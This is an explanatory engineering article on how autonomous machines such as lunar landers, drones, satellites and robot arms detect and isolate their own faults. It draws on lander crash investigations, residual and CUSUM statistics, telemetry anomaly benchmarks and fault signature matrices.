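# How autonomous systems detect their own faults, and how far their reports about themselves can be trusted

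## Faults, anomalies and the question of which is which

Fault diagnosis is the branch of control engineering that deals with detecting that a machine has gone wrong and working out which part is responsible. In a factory, a person can usually walk up to a doubtful instrument and check it. An autonomous system, such as a spacecraft, drone, warehouse robot or software agent, often has to make the diagnosis without help and within seconds. A surprising reading may mean that the world is not as expected or that the instrument is broken. The system cannot tell which from the reading alone, and acting on the wrong explanation can be disastrous.

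The Tokyo company ispace lost a lunar lander to this problem in April 2023. HAKUTO-R Mission 1 had two sources for its altitude. An inertial measurement unit sensed acceleration and rotation, from which a computer could work out how far the craft had moved from a known starting point. A laser rangefinder measured the distance to the ground directly. According to SpaceNews's report on the company's briefing, the two agreed until the lander crossed the rim of Atlas Crater, where the ground dropped away and the rangefinder's reading correctly rose by about 3 km.

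According to the analysis ispace (2023) published a month later, this reading differed from the software's altitude estimate by more than the software allowed. The software classified the reading as a sensor fault and ignored the rangefinder's data from then on. Its estimate reached zero while the lander was still about 5 km up. The lander was upright and had slowed to less than 1 m/s, as planned for touchdown, and it kept descending slowly until the propellant ran out. It then fell and hit the surface at more than 100 m/s.

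Ryo Ujiie, the company's chief technology officer, told reporters the rule that rejected the reading was there "to make our control system more robust against a sensor hardware failure." It would have suited the original landing site, Lacus Somniorum, a plain with few craters, where a sudden jump of 3 km almost certainly means a broken instrument. But ispace moved the site after completing its critical design review in February 2021, and its later simulations did not adequately cover the terrain along the new route, where a crater rim could cause the same jump in a working sensor's readings.

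### The control loop

An autonomous machine repeats the same loop many times a second. Sensors take measurements, and an estimator turns them into a state, the machine's best current estimate of where it is and how it is moving. A controller uses the state to choose a command, and actuators such as motors or thrusters carry it out. The machine moves, and the sensors measure again. In *UAV-SEAD*, a collection of 1,396 real flight logs, Kabaoglu and Sariel (2026) define a drone's state as its position, orientation and velocity.

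The estimator is where the lander's trouble began. The usual kind works by predicting and correcting. It predicts the new state from the old one, then moves the prediction part of the way towards what the sensors measured:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

The difference in brackets is the residual, and K is a weight, between 0 and 1 in the simplest case, that expresses how far to trust the sensor. Suppose the predicted altitude is 2 km and the measured altitude is 5 km. With K at 0.5, the new estimate is 3.5 km, and a few more updates bring it close to the true altitude. With K at 0, the estimate stays at 2 km however many readings arrive. Shutting out the rangefinder amounted to setting K to 0 permanently. That left the inertial unit, which cannot detect a cliff beneath it, so nothing on board could reveal the mistake anymore.

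### Fault, failure, anomaly

A fault is a defect in a component, program or model, whether or not it has had any effect yet. A failure is the loss of a function the system was supposed to deliver. An anomaly is a departure from expected behaviour or readings, which may or may not come from a fault. For example, a gust that pushes a drone off its path is an anomaly, even though nothing in the drone is defective. In the lander's case, the anomaly was the 3 km disagreement and the failure was the loss of the soft landing. The fault was in the software's rejection rule, which did not allow for a crater rim. This fault had been on board since the launch in December 2022 without doing any harm.

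Detection is deciding that something is wrong, and isolation is deciding which component or cause is responsible. The standard vocabularies differ on what detection establishes. *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, from IFAC, the international federation of control engineers, defines it as determining which faults are present. NASA (2012), in a draft handbook on fault management, requires only determining that something unexpected has occurred. By NASA's definition, the lander's software made a correct detection at the crater rim and went wrong afterwards, when it named a cause.

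### Five explanations for one reading

Any surprising reading has at least five possible explanations, and spacecraft have supplied clear examples of most of them.

- The world is not as the system expected. This was the case at Atlas Crater.
- The sensor has failed. That happened to ispace on its next attempt, in June 2025. ispace (2025) traced the crash of its Resilience lander to the hardware of the laser rangefinder, which produced valid measurements too late for the craft to brake.
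- An actuator has failed. JAXA's *Outcome for the Smart Lander for Investigating Moon (SLIM)'s Moon Landing* (2024) describes how the Japanese space agency's lander most likely lost the thrust of one of its two main engines about 50 m above the surface.
- The model is wrong. When the parachute of the European test lander Schiaparelli opened over Mars in October 2016, the craft rotated faster than its designers expected. Tolker-Nielsen (2017), in *EXOMARS 2016*, the European Space Agency's inquiry report, notes that the simulated parachute had no sideways movement as it filled.
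- The computer, or the monitor that does the checking, has itself failed. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists some of the ways: stale information, a wrong threshold, an interrupted service, more alerts than anyone can handle.

The two ispace crashes looked much alike from the ground. *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace's Mission 2* (2025) reports that company officials had to stress that the causes were different and that the software fixes made after the first crash had worked. A simple rule to trust the rangefinder would probably have prevented the first lander's false altitude estimate, but it would not have helped the second lander, which had no valid reading until it was too late.

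The five explanations can also overlap. At Atlas Crater, the terrain was unexpected because the terrain model was incomplete, so an engineer could classify the case either way. Inspecting each sensor separately does not settle which explanation applies because, as Kabaoglu and Sariel point out, a faulty input can look normal and still be inconsistent with the vehicle's true state. Sometimes a machine's measurements cannot distinguish between two explanations, which engineers then call an ambiguity group.

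Systems that use machine learning still face this choice. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated driving agent with a rule close to the lander's. The agent has a world model, a neural network trained to predict what it will observe next. In the single-camera version, the network tries to reconstruct each incoming image. If the reconstruction error is more than five standard deviations from its normal average, the agent discards the image and acts on its own prediction. On a four-lane driving task, this method scored highest under every type of corruption tested.

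Their rule is better than the lander's in two respects. The agent accepts the camera again as soon as an image passes the test, and the test leaves out the agent's running history, so a prediction that has drifted cannot alone cause a good image to be rejected. But all the corruptions tested (glare, noise, jitter, blocked regions and colour distortion) came from the sensor. The experiments therefore measure what an agent gains by distrusting a broken camera, but not what it loses by distrusting a working camera that is pointed at something new, which is the kind of mistake that destroyed the lander. Zollicoffer and colleagues say that an AI system cannot know which part of an observation is noise and which is information it should act on.

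### Right and wrong verdicts

Setting the true condition against the system's verdict gives a short table.

| True condition | Verdict | Name | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | No fault | Correct verdict | Nothing |
| No fault | Fault | False alarm | A needless stop, or the loss of a healthy part |
| Fault | No fault | Missed fault | The system goes on acting on bad data or with a broken part |
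| Fault in A | Fault in B | Right alarm, wrong cause | The system drops a healthy part and keeps the faulty one |
| Fault in A | Fault in A | Correct verdict | Only what the fault itself costs |

SLIM belongs in the bottom row. Its onboard software identified the anomaly and continued the descent on the remaining engine, and the craft touched down at about 1.4 m/s or less, some 55 m from its target. Although the software's verdict was correct, the craft came to rest in the wrong attitude, with its solar cells unable to generate power. The software did not need to identify the cause of the lost thrust. Five days after the landing, JAXA was still investigating it and had not ruled out a cause outside the engine.

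Designers trade false alarms against missed faults whenever they set a threshold. A tighter limit on the gap between prediction and measurement catches more faults but also rejects more good readings. Which error is worse depends on what the machine can do next. A warehouse robot that halts for no reason loses a minute, but a lander on its final approach cannot halt. Hakuto-R's software rejected a true signal at Atlas Crater, whereas the Mars Polar Lander's software accepted a false one in 1999. NASA's software engineering handbook attributes the Mars Polar Lander crash to spurious sensor signals that led to a premature engine shutdown.

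Detecting a fault but misidentifying its cause can be worse than raising no alarm. If one of two sensors is bad and the system discards the other, it loses its only means of correcting the error. Hakuto-R arguably belongs in this row as well. If errors in the software's model count as faults, something really was wrong, but the software attributed the problem to the wrong part. If only hardware faults count, the alarm was false, because the rangefinder was healthy.

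### What "reliably" has to specify

A claim that a robot reliably detects its own faults means little unless it includes a list of faults, an error rate and a time limit. IFAC similarly defines reliability in terms of stated conditions, a scope and a period of time, and NASA defines failure tolerance by the number and types of independent causes that a system can withstand.

*When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail* (2026) shows how much the list of faults matters when testing a method for identifying the faulty sensor on a walking robot. On the four-legged Go2, the method identified the right sensor for 27 of 37 injected faults (73 per cent), which included offsets, drift, spikes and stuck readings. On two other four-legged robots, with a list of 13 faults, it identified the right sensor for 6 (46 per cent) and 8 (62 per cent). None of these figures covers sensors that break in ways not on the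 lists.

The error rate has to cover false alarms as well as missed faults, because real faults are rare. Kabaoglu and Sariel, who collected their flights without injecting any faults, note that hundreds of flights may pass before a natural anomaly occurs. Suppose one flight in 500 has a fault, and a detector catches every fault but also raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of healthy flights. Over 1,000 flights, it will report two real faults and about ten false ones. An operator who knows only that the detector catches every fault would not know that most of its alarms are false.

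NASA defines time to criticality as the interval between a failure and the point at which its effects irrevocably compromise an objective. Detecting the fault after that point can help investigators but cannot save the objective. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* therefore recommends that designers specify a signal, a threshold, and a required response with a deadline for every monitored condition. Testing whether a detector meets a deadline is difficult. The labels in the drone collection, for example, mark anomalous stretches of flight but not exactly when each anomaly began, so they cannot be used to measure precisely how late a detector was.

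### When the faulty part does the judging

All of this assumes that the system judging whether there is a fault is itself working, which was not the case on the Schiaparelli lander. When the parachute opened, the craft's rotation drove the inertial unit to the top of its measuring range, and the unit set a flag to indicate this. While the flag stayed set, the software treated the craft as turning steadily at the maximum rate, when it was actually swinging back and forth. Adding up that constant rate produced an error of about 165 degrees in the estimated attitude, so the software calculated that the lander was almost upside down while it was hanging under its parachute.

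About a minute later the radar altimeter came on and delivered accurate measurements. The software checked the radar and the inertial unit for consistency, but it used the faulty attitude estimate to convert radar range into altitude. A radar measures distance along its beam, so the software multiplied that distance by the cosine of the beam's estimated angle from the vertical. The cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97, so a range of 4 km would become an altitude of nearly 4 km below ground. No part of the program checked whether such an altitude was plausible.

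The check correctly failed, and kept failing for more than five seconds. The software then accepted the radar data anyway, on the grounds that landing without it was impossible. Tolker-Nielsen records that the attitude estimate was never questioned. Because the calculated altitude was negative, the software released the parachute, fired the thrusters for three seconds and switched them off about 3.7 km above the surface. The lander hit the ground at roughly 150 m/s. Unlike Hakuto-R, which crashed after its software rejected a good sensor, Schiaparelli crashed while using one, because its software relied on the wrong attitude estimate to interpret every radar reading.

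The same dependence can go unnoticed in newer designs. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that monitors, planners and recovery mechanisms may share sensors, internal states or clocks, and so fail together. In a hypothetical case from *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), a knock shifts the camera mount on a mobile robot, so an obstacle appears farther from the planned path than it is. The planner chooses a route that passes too close to the obstacle, and a collision monitor that uses the same estimate may accept it. The robot then turns, which takes the obstacle out of the camera's view and removes the evidence that might have corrected the error. A proximity sensor on a different mount could prevent a collision if it covers the right area and responds in time for the robot to stop.

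A second source of evidence can reveal a fault that one set of sensors misses, and help correct it. In *How Uncertain Is My Action?* (2026), researchers offset the base joint of a real robot arm by 10 degrees in a way that the joint sensors could not detect. Using a camera on the wrist, they estimated the rotation at 10.1 degrees. Correcting for it cut the typical error in reaching a target from 36–38 mm to between 3.0 and 5.5 mm, about what the arm shows when it repeats the same healthy movement. However, the camera's zero point drifted with the arm's responsiveness, so the researchers had to reference each estimate to parts of the same session in which they knew the arm was working normally.

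## Detecting that something is wrong by comparing prediction with measurement

The wrist camera on that robot arm revealed the offset because its images disagreed with what the joint sensors implied. Most automatic fault detection relies on a disagreement of this kind, although the prediction usually comes from a mathematical model of the machine. The detector repeats the same steps for every new sample:

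1. A model takes the latest estimate of the machine's state and the commands sent to its actuators, and predicts the next reading, ŷ.
2. The sensor delivers the actual reading, y.
3. The detector subtracts the prediction to get the residual, r = y − ŷ.
4. It divides the residual by σ, the standard deviation that residuals have when nothing is wrong: z = r / σ.
5. It raises an alarm if z lies outside a fixed range, such as −3 to +3.

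Suppose a drone's model predicts an altitude of 100 m with a standard deviation of 0.4 m, and the altimeter's noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 m. If the two errors are independent, the residual (the measurement minus the prediction) has a standard deviation of σ = √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5 m. A reading of 101.8 m gives a residual of 1.8 m and z = 1.8/0.5 = 3.6, which triggers an alarm. The detector divides by σ before applying a threshold because the same 1.8 m would be unremarkable for a satellite receiver with a σ of 5 m.

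Ideally, a residual responds only to faults. Varga (2019), in *Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, turns this into mathematical conditions for linear systems. Commands and outside disturbances must not affect the residual at all, every fault must affect it, and as little noise as possible should get through. This generally requires more measurements than unknown disturbances. A drone with a single altimeter over unmapped ground does not meet this requirement, because any residual unaffected by the height of the ground is also unaffected by an offset in the altimeter.

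Noise sets a second limit. If the noise never exceeds δ, and the filter passes the weakest fault signal η times as strongly as the noise, Varga puts the smallest detectable fault at δ / η. Lowering the threshold does not make smaller faults detectable, because noise alone would then set off the alarm.

### The Kalman filter's built-in test

The Kalman filter is a predict-and-correct estimator that recalculates its weight K at every step, using the uncertainty of the prediction and the noise of the sensor. In the drone example, K is 0.4² / 0.5² = 0.64. The filter has to compute the residual anyway in order to correct its estimate, so a fault test costs almost nothing extra. In this setting engineers call the residual the innovation. Willsky (1984), in *Detection of Abrupt Changes in Dynamic Systems*, gives the equations for any number of sensors:

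innovation: γ = y − C x̂

expected covariance: V = C P Cᵀ + R

normalised squared innovation: d² = γᵀ V⁻¹ γ

Here x̂ is the predicted state, C converts a state into the readings it should produce, P is the uncertainty of the prediction and R is the sensor noise. With one sensor, d² is z². If the model is right and the noise is Gaussian, d² follows the chi-squared distribution, with as many degrees of freedom as there are measurements. For healthy readings, d² then has a probability of 0.0027 of exceeding a threshold of 9 for one measurement, 11.8 for two and 14.2 for three.

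The joint test can catch faults that separate tests miss. Suppose the drone has two altimeters, each with a noise of 0.3 m, and compares both with the same prediction. If both read 1 m above the prediction, each residual is 2σ and d² is 4.9. This doesn't trigger an alarm, because one modest error in the prediction would explain both readings. If one reads 1 m above the prediction and the other 1 m below, each residual is still 2σ, but d² is 22.2, well over the threshold, because an error in the prediction would shift both residuals in the same direction.

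Willsky points out that successive residuals are independent of one another when the model is correct, but not when it is wrong. A detector can therefore also look for runs of residuals with the same sign, even if none of them is large.

### False alarms and base rates

With Gaussian noise, z falls outside ±3 with a probability of 0.0027 per sample. At 10 samples a second, that means a false alarm about every 37 seconds. A common remedy is to raise an alarm only after several samples in a row fall outside ±3. The chance of three in a row is 0.0027³, or about 2 in 100 million, which reduces false alarms to roughly one every 59 days.

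Requiring three samples in a row over the threshold delays detection. A fault that shifts the residual by exactly 3σ puts about half the samples over the threshold. A single-sample rule detects it after 2 samples on average, but the three-in-a-row rule takes 14, or 1.4 seconds.

The figure of 59 days also depends heavily on the errors being independent. If each disturbance, such as a gust, lasts a second, ten residuals in a row carry the same error. False alarms then occur about every six minutes under either rule, so waiting for three exceedances gains nothing. Real errors usually lie between these extremes, so a designer has to measure the false-alarm rate on recorded data instead of calculating it from σ.

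When faults are rare, a smaller share of the alarms from a continuously running detector are real, as in the earlier example of one faulty flight in 500. Suppose a machine develops one fault per 1,000 hours, and its detector catches 99 per cent of faults and gives one false alarm per 100 hours. Over 1,000 hours, the detector will give on average 0.99 real alarms and 10 false ones, so only about 9 per cent of its alarms are real. Catching the last 1 per cent of faults would hardly change that. For half the alarms to be real, the designer must cut false alarms to about one per 1,000 hours. For nine in ten to be real, the rate must fall to about one per 9,000 hours.

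A false-alarm rate of one per 100 hours is already demanding. At 10 samples a second, it allows one false alarm in 3.6 million samples, which requires a single-sample threshold of about 5.1σ if the noise is still Gaussian that far from the mean. A satellite with 58 monitored channels, each with its own detector achieving this rate, would produce a false alarm about every 1.7 hours.

### Small shifts and slow drifts

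A high threshold on single samples is bad at catching small errors that last. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence instead. It keeps two running totals, one for readings that are too high and one for readings that are too low:

C⁺ = max(0, previous C⁺ + z − k)

C⁻ = max(0, previous C⁻ − z − k)

The alarm goes off when either total exceeds a limit h. In a healthy system z averages zero, so subtracting k keeps pulling both totals back to zero. If a fault shifts the average of z to 1 and k is 0.5, C⁺ grows by about 0.5 per sample and passes a limit of 5 after about ten samples. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting k to half the shift the designer wants to catch. With that setting, no other test with the same false-alarm rate detects the shift sooner on average.

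The statistics package SigmaXL uses k = 0.5 and h = 5 as its defaults. These values suit a factory that inspects a few samples an hour, but on the drone they give a false alarm about every 465 samples, or every 47 seconds. Raising h to 14 reduces this to about one per 100 hours. The test then needs about 28 samples, or just under three seconds, to detect a shift of 1σ. A single-sample threshold with the same false-alarm rate would take about an hour and a half on average to detect the same shift.

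When a sensor drifts, the cumulative sum starts to climb steadily once the error exceeds k. Suppose the drone's altimeter drifts by 1 cm a second and σ is 0.5 m. The error passes k after 25 seconds, and the sum reaches 14 about 12 seconds later, when the altimeter is off by about 0.37 m. The single-sample threshold typically takes about two minutes to detect the drift.

These figures assume that the prediction stays correct while the sensor drifts, and often it does not. If the drifting altimeter is the filter's only source of altitude, each correction moves the estimate a little towards the false reading, and the next prediction starts from there. In the simplest case, where the model expects the drone to stay where it is, the residual settles at the drift per sample divided by K, which is 1 mm / 0.64, or about 1.6 mm. After ten minutes the estimate is 6 m wrong, but the residual is still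 1.6 mm, and no test can pick that out of noise with a σ of 0.5 m. To catch the drift, the detector needs a prediction that does not depend on the suspect altimeter, such as one based on a barometer. Barometers have errors too, and Kabaoglu and Sariel list sudden weather changes and airflow from nearby rotors among the causes.

### Stuck sensors and faults that feedback hides

A stuck sensor keeps giving the same output whatever the machine does. If an altimeter freezes at 100 m while the drone is hovering at 100 m, its reading is correct and the residual is small. The error appears only when the drone climbs or descends, which may be the worst moment to discover it. An early clue is the absence of the jitter found in a working sensor's readings. In a healthy system d² should average about 1 per measurement, so a long run of values near zero is an anomaly. This check is less useful for sensors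 that round coarsely, because they often repeat the same value even when healthy.

In one of Kabaoglu and Sariel's flights, the filter discarded correct readings from the distance sensor. The autopilot was alternately raising and lowering the thrust, and the sensor showed the drone's height changing, but the estimated altitude stayed flat. The filter had treated the sudden change as an outlier, much as Hakuto-R's software did at the crater rim. A person reading the log could see the mistake because the thrust commands agreed with the distance sensor.

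Feedback control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, if a drone that hovers at 50 per cent throttle loses a fifth of its thrust to worn propellers, it begins to sink. The controller raises the throttle until the drone is back at its original altitude, where it now hovers at 62.5 per cent. A detector that monitors only altitude can no longer detect the fault. If the loss reaches one half, the drone needs full throttle just to hover, and any further loss makes it fall.

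Kabaoglu and Sariel describe a flight that ended with a drone descending while its thrust was still rising, which is physically contradictory. The thrust had previously been enough to hold the drone at its intended height. When the drone began to descend, the motors had reached their output limits and the current was spiking.

A hidden fault therefore shows up in the commands. Varga's residual generators take in the commands as well as the measurements, and a model given a throttle setting of 62.5 per cent predicts a climb. The drone is only hovering, so the residual is large. A heavier payload would produce the same residual, though, so the residual shows that something has changed but not what.

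Feedback control turns sensor drift into a real error in the system's behavior. For example, if a drone's controller holds the measured altitude at 100 m and the altimeter gradually starts to read high, the drone descends while its flight log still shows a steady 100 m.

### Detectors that learn from data

Writing an accurate model of a whole satellite or a custom-built drone is slow, so many recent detectors learn one from recorded data. Some forecast the next reading from earlier ones. Others, called autoencoders, compress a stretch of data into a few numbers and try to reconstruct it, because a network trained on normal data should reconstruct abnormal data badly. In both cases the forecasting or reconstruction error replaces the residual, and the detector still needs a threshold. A third kind makes no prediction and instead learns from labelled examples to classify data as normal or abnormal,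 which works only if someone has recorded and labelled enough anomalies.

Kabaoglu and Sariel built their drone collection to supply such data, and have not yet tested a detector on it. It contains just over 52 hours of flight by six configurations of four-rotor drone. Experts found nothing wrong in 900 of the 1,396 flights and marked about two and a half hours of the others as anomalous. Half of that time involved errors in position data from external sources such as camera-based tracking. In 141 flights, more than a quarter of those in which they noticed a problem, the experts saw signs of abnormal behaviour but could not assign it to any of their four categories.

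More than a third of the flights show some problem because the researchers logged flights throughout development, including those of immature systems. The proportion therefore doesn't show how often a finished drone goes wrong. Real anomalies would be far rarer in routine service, so a detector tuned to that proportion would produce a larger share of false alarms.

### Tests on spacecraft telemetry

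The largest public test uses telemetry, the stream of readings that a spacecraft sends to the ground. For *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry*, Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues (2024) assembled 14 years of data from one satellite and three and a half years from another, about 1.5 billion data points. Spacecraft engineers and machine-learning specialists labelled the unusual events. The detectors have to monitor 58 channels on the first satellite and 47 on the second. To protect the missions, the researchers removed the channels' names and physical meanings, so the benchmark cannot be used to measure how well a physics-based model would have done.

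Most of the unusual events on Mission 2 are harmless. The engineers labelled 31 anomalies and 613 rare nominal events, such as planned manoeuvres, calibrations and resets. Sometimes the two look identical in the readings. A reset is nominal if the ground commanded it and an anomaly otherwise, so a detector needs a record of the commands operators sent.

The benchmark reports precision, roughly the share of alarms that match a real event, and recall, the share of events that the detector finds. It lowers the precision of any detector that flags a lot of normal data. A combined score gives precision more weight, because every false alarm costs engineers time:

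F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

On all the channels of Mission 1, a simple three-standard-deviation rule found 85 per cent of events, with a precision below 0.001. The best method was a version of Telemanom, which forecasts each channel with a neural network and adjusts its threshold as the forecasting errors change. It found 87 per cent of events, with a precision of 0.050. On an easier subset of six channels, the same method had a precision of 0.999 but found only 42 per cent of events. Kotowski and colleagues attribute much of the full set's difficulty to its number of channels, since each adds chances for a false detection. On the full set of Mission 2, a five-standard-deviation rule beat all the neural networks. No method could accurately distinguish the nine real anomalies in the test period from the harmless events around them.

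Later work has raised the scores considerably. *A Hierarchical Ensemble Pipeline for Anomaly Detection in ESA Satellite Telemetry* (Allegrini and Pompei, May 2026) describes an entry in a public competition on the Mission 1 data. The entry learns short characteristic patterns from labelled anomalies, searches each channel for them and combines the results. It reached an F0.5 of 0.931 on the part of the test data that gave competitors feedback, and 0.853 on the larger part that stayed hidden until the end. The competition counted rare nominal events as correct detections, so the result shows that software can find unusual telemetry, but not that it can distinguish a fault from a planned manoeuvre.

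*Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (Nguyen, Rozenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared five detectors, three of which learned from labelled anomalies. A network that learns which channels influence one another scored best on Mission 1's full set of channels but came third on Mission 2. The comparison needs some caution because one detector has exactly the same five scores for all of Mission 1 as for a subset of Mission 2, which is probably a copying error.

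Operators of a new satellite have no labelled anomalies to learn from. In *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding*, Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a detector on each month's unlabelled data and tested it on the following month. For Mission 1 they used an autoencoder. For Mission 2, where the data fall into distinct operating modes, they measured how far each sample lay from the usual clusters. They set the threshold using extreme value theory, fitting a curve to the most extreme 2 per cent of anomaly scores rather than assuming Gaussian noise.

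| Results on all channels | Mission 1: precision / recall / F0.5 | Mission 2: precision / recall / F0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Kotowski and colleagues, best method | 0.050 / 0.870 / 0.061 | 0.203 / 0.972 / 0.241 |
| Nguyen and colleagues, best of five | 0.832 / 0.627 / 0.781 | 0.243 / 0.687 / 0.279 |
| Alcarria and colleagues | 0.852 / 0.408 / 0.700 | 0.721 / 0.621 / 0.698 |

The rows are only roughly comparable because Nguyen and colleagues define precision without the penalty for flagging normal data, and Alcarria and colleagues test month by month instead of on the second half of each mission. They also chose the type of detector for each satellite after analysing its complete record, which an operator in the second month of a mission could not do.

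The combined score can also make a detector look better than it would be in use. On Mission 1, Alcarria and colleagues' detector scores 0.700 but misses about six in ten events. On Mission 2, it finds more of the events but also flags about a fifth of the normal samples. Whether either result is acceptable depends on what else would catch the missed events and how many alarms the engineers on duty can investigate.

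Monthly retraining also brings back the problem of slow drift. Alcarria and colleagues retrain the detector so that it can follow gradual changes in the telemetry as a satellite ages or changes its routine. But a slowly failing part also causes gradual changes, and without labels the detector may learn each month's slightly worse readings as normal. They limit changes in the threshold to 5 per cent a month, which would still allow it to rise by 80 per cent in a year.

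## Working out whether the fault is in the sensor, the machine, the model or the world

An alarm from any of these detectors shows that a prediction and a measurement disagree, but not which of them is wrong. The right response depends on the cause. A machine should stop using a broken sensor, compensate for a weak motor and correct a wrong model, but it should accept the reading from a working sensor that has detected something unexpected. To isolate the cause, it needs several residuals that respond to different faults.

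### The signature matrix

Engineers list possible causes in a fault signature matrix, with a row for each residual and a column for each cause. A cell contains 1 if the cause changes the residual and 0 if it does not. Each column is that cause's signature. When an alarm goes off, the software marks every residual that has crossed its threshold and looks for a column with the same pattern. In *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (Varga, 2018), a detectable fault must have at least one 1 in its column, and an isolable fault must have a column unlike any other. Causes with identical columns form an ambiguity group.

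Suppose a landing craft has one laser rangefinder, R1. Its computer predicts the distance to the ground, P, by subtracting the terrain height on a map from the inertial unit's estimate of the craft's height. If P is 2 km and R1 reads 5 km, the rangefinder may be faulty, the ground may be lower than the map shows, or the inertial estimate may have drifted. Each of these changes the only residual, R1 − P, so all three have the same one-cell column.

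The residual's history can help narrow down the cause. Inertial errors build up gradually, so a jump of 3 km within a second practically rules out drift. But a rangefinder fault and a cliff can both cause a jump, and Hakuto-R's software wrongly classified a jump caused by a cliff as a rangefinder fault.

A second rangefinder, R2, gives two more residuals:

| Residual | Fault in R1 | Fault in R2 | Step in the terrain | Inertial drift | Same fault in R1 and R2 |
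|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 − P | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| R2 − P | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| R1 − R2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A fault in either rangefinder alone now has its own column, but the other three causes remain an ambiguity group. Both rangefinders point at the same ground, and the computer compares both with the same prediction, so a cliff or a drifting inertial unit shifts R1 − P and R2 − P equally. A bug in their shared software has the same effect.

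Two different instruments break these ties. A Doppler radar measures the craft's speed relative to the ground from the change in frequency of the reflected waves. A cliff changes the distance to the ground but not the speed, so comparing the radar's speed with the inertial unit's speed separates drift from terrain. A radar altimeter, R3, measures distance without a laser, so a fault peculiar to the lasers does not affect it:

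| Residual | Step in the terrain | Inertial drift | Same fault in R1 and R2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doppler speed − inertial speed | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| R3 − P | 1 | 1 | 0 |

All the columns now differ, including those for the two new instruments, because a fault in either one changes only its own row.

A slow fault can still produce the wrong pattern for a while. Suppose an accelerometer develops an error of 0.01 m/s², and the thresholds are 0.5 m/s for speed and 50 m for altitude. The speed residual crosses its threshold after 50 seconds, when the altitude error is only 12.5 m, but the altitude residuals take 100 seconds to cross theirs. For the 50 seconds in between, the pattern matches a broken Doppler radar, so software that acts on the first match will stop using a radar that works.

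The matrix also covers only the causes that someone has listed. For example, if a timing error delays every reading by a second while the craft falls at a steady 50 m/s, all three altitude instruments read 50 m too high and the speed reading is correct, which is the same signature as a drop in the terrain.

### Several faults at once

Varga calls a matrix weakly isolating if all its columns differ, and strongly isolating if it can identify any combination of simultaneous faults. The two-rangefinder matrix is far from strongly isolating, because all three residuals change both when R1 breaks as the craft crosses a cliff and when R1 and R2 break separately.

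For a linear system without noise, Jia, Trentelman and Camlibel (2020), in *Fault detection and isolation for linear structured systems*, give an exact condition. They write the system as dx/dt = Ax + Lf and y = Cx, where x is the state, f lists the faults and y holds the measurements. For each fault i, Lᵢ is its column of L, and dᵢ is the smallest whole number for which this vector is not zero:

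vᵢ = C A^(dᵢ − 1) Lᵢ

A fault's vector is the direction in which the fault first appears in the measurements. A filter of this kind can separate the faults, in any combination, if and only if every fault has such a vector and the vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. With five measurements, the filter can therefore separate at most five faults.

The same idea explains the trouble with the rangefinders. In the pair (R1 − P, R2 − P), a fault in R1 has the direction (1, 0), a fault in R2 has (0, 1) and a drop in the terrain has (1, 1). Since (1, 1) is the sum of the other two, equal faults in both rangefinders look the same as a drop in the terrain. A designer can rule out the double fault only by assuming that the rangefinders never fail together in the same way.

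### Finding the ties at the design stage

Designers can find many of these ties before they know any numbers. A structural model records only which variables appear in which equations. As *Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals* (2019) points out, it needs no parameter values, so it is useful early in a design. Cheng, D'Arpino and Rizzoni (2020), in *Optimal Sensor Placement in Lithium-Ion Battery Pack for Fault Detection and Isolation*, give the two definitions that matter here:

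- A fault is structurally detectable if its equation belongs to the over-determined part of the model, where there are more equations than unknowns.
- A fault is structurally isolable from another if its equation still belongs to an over-determined part after the designer deletes the other fault's equation.

On the landing craft, the unknown is the true distance to the ground, h. With one rangefinder there are two equations, P = h for the predicted distance and R1 = h for the rangefinder reading, so a fault in either is detectable. But a rangefinder fault can't be isolated from a prediction fault, because deleting P = h leaves one equation for one unknown and nothing to check it against. A second rangefinder adds R2 = h, so two equations remain after the deletion and a fault in R1 can be isolated. Inertial drift and a wrong map both affect P = h, and deleting that equation removes both faults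 at once, so no number of extra rangefinders can separate them.

Cheng and colleagues apply the method to batteries. Their model of a single cell has four equations and five unknowns (voltage, current, open-circuit voltage, charge and temperature), so without sensors no fault is detectable. With a current sensor and a voltage sensor, the electrical part has five equations for four unknowns, which makes electrical faults detectable. Temperature still appears in only one equation, so a cooling fault stays undetectable until someone adds a temperature sensor, though every added sensor can itself develop a fault.

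Even if a system passes a structural test, a fault's effect may be too small to detect above the noise. Jia and colleagues also distinguish conditions that hold for at least one system with a given pattern of connections from those that hold for every such system. A designer who does not yet know the parameters needs the second kind to be sure.

### Ambiguity groups in a robot arm

Engineers at Caltech and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory worked out the ambiguity groups of a real seven-joint arm on a mock-up of a lander for icy moons. *AI Space Cortex* (Touma, Daş and colleagues, 2025) describes the control system, which includes a fault-diagnosis program called MONSID. MONSID runs commands forward through a model of the arm and sensor readings backward through it. This gives several values for the same quantity at each point in the model, and a lasting disagreement between them indicates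 a fault.

The arm has three kinds of ambiguity group:

- Each joint's encoder, the sensor that measures its angle, is in a group of its own.
- Each joint's motor shares a group with the command that drives it.
- The arm's geometry shares a group with the camera-based measurement of where the end of the arm is.

The program can therefore tell a bad encoder from a bad motor, but not a bent arm from a bad camera measurement. Touma and colleagues say that engineers could use images from the mast camera to find the bent link if they believe the camera is working, but whether it is working is part of what they would need to find out. More sensors would make the groups of indistinguishable faults smaller, but the team had to work with the arm as built.

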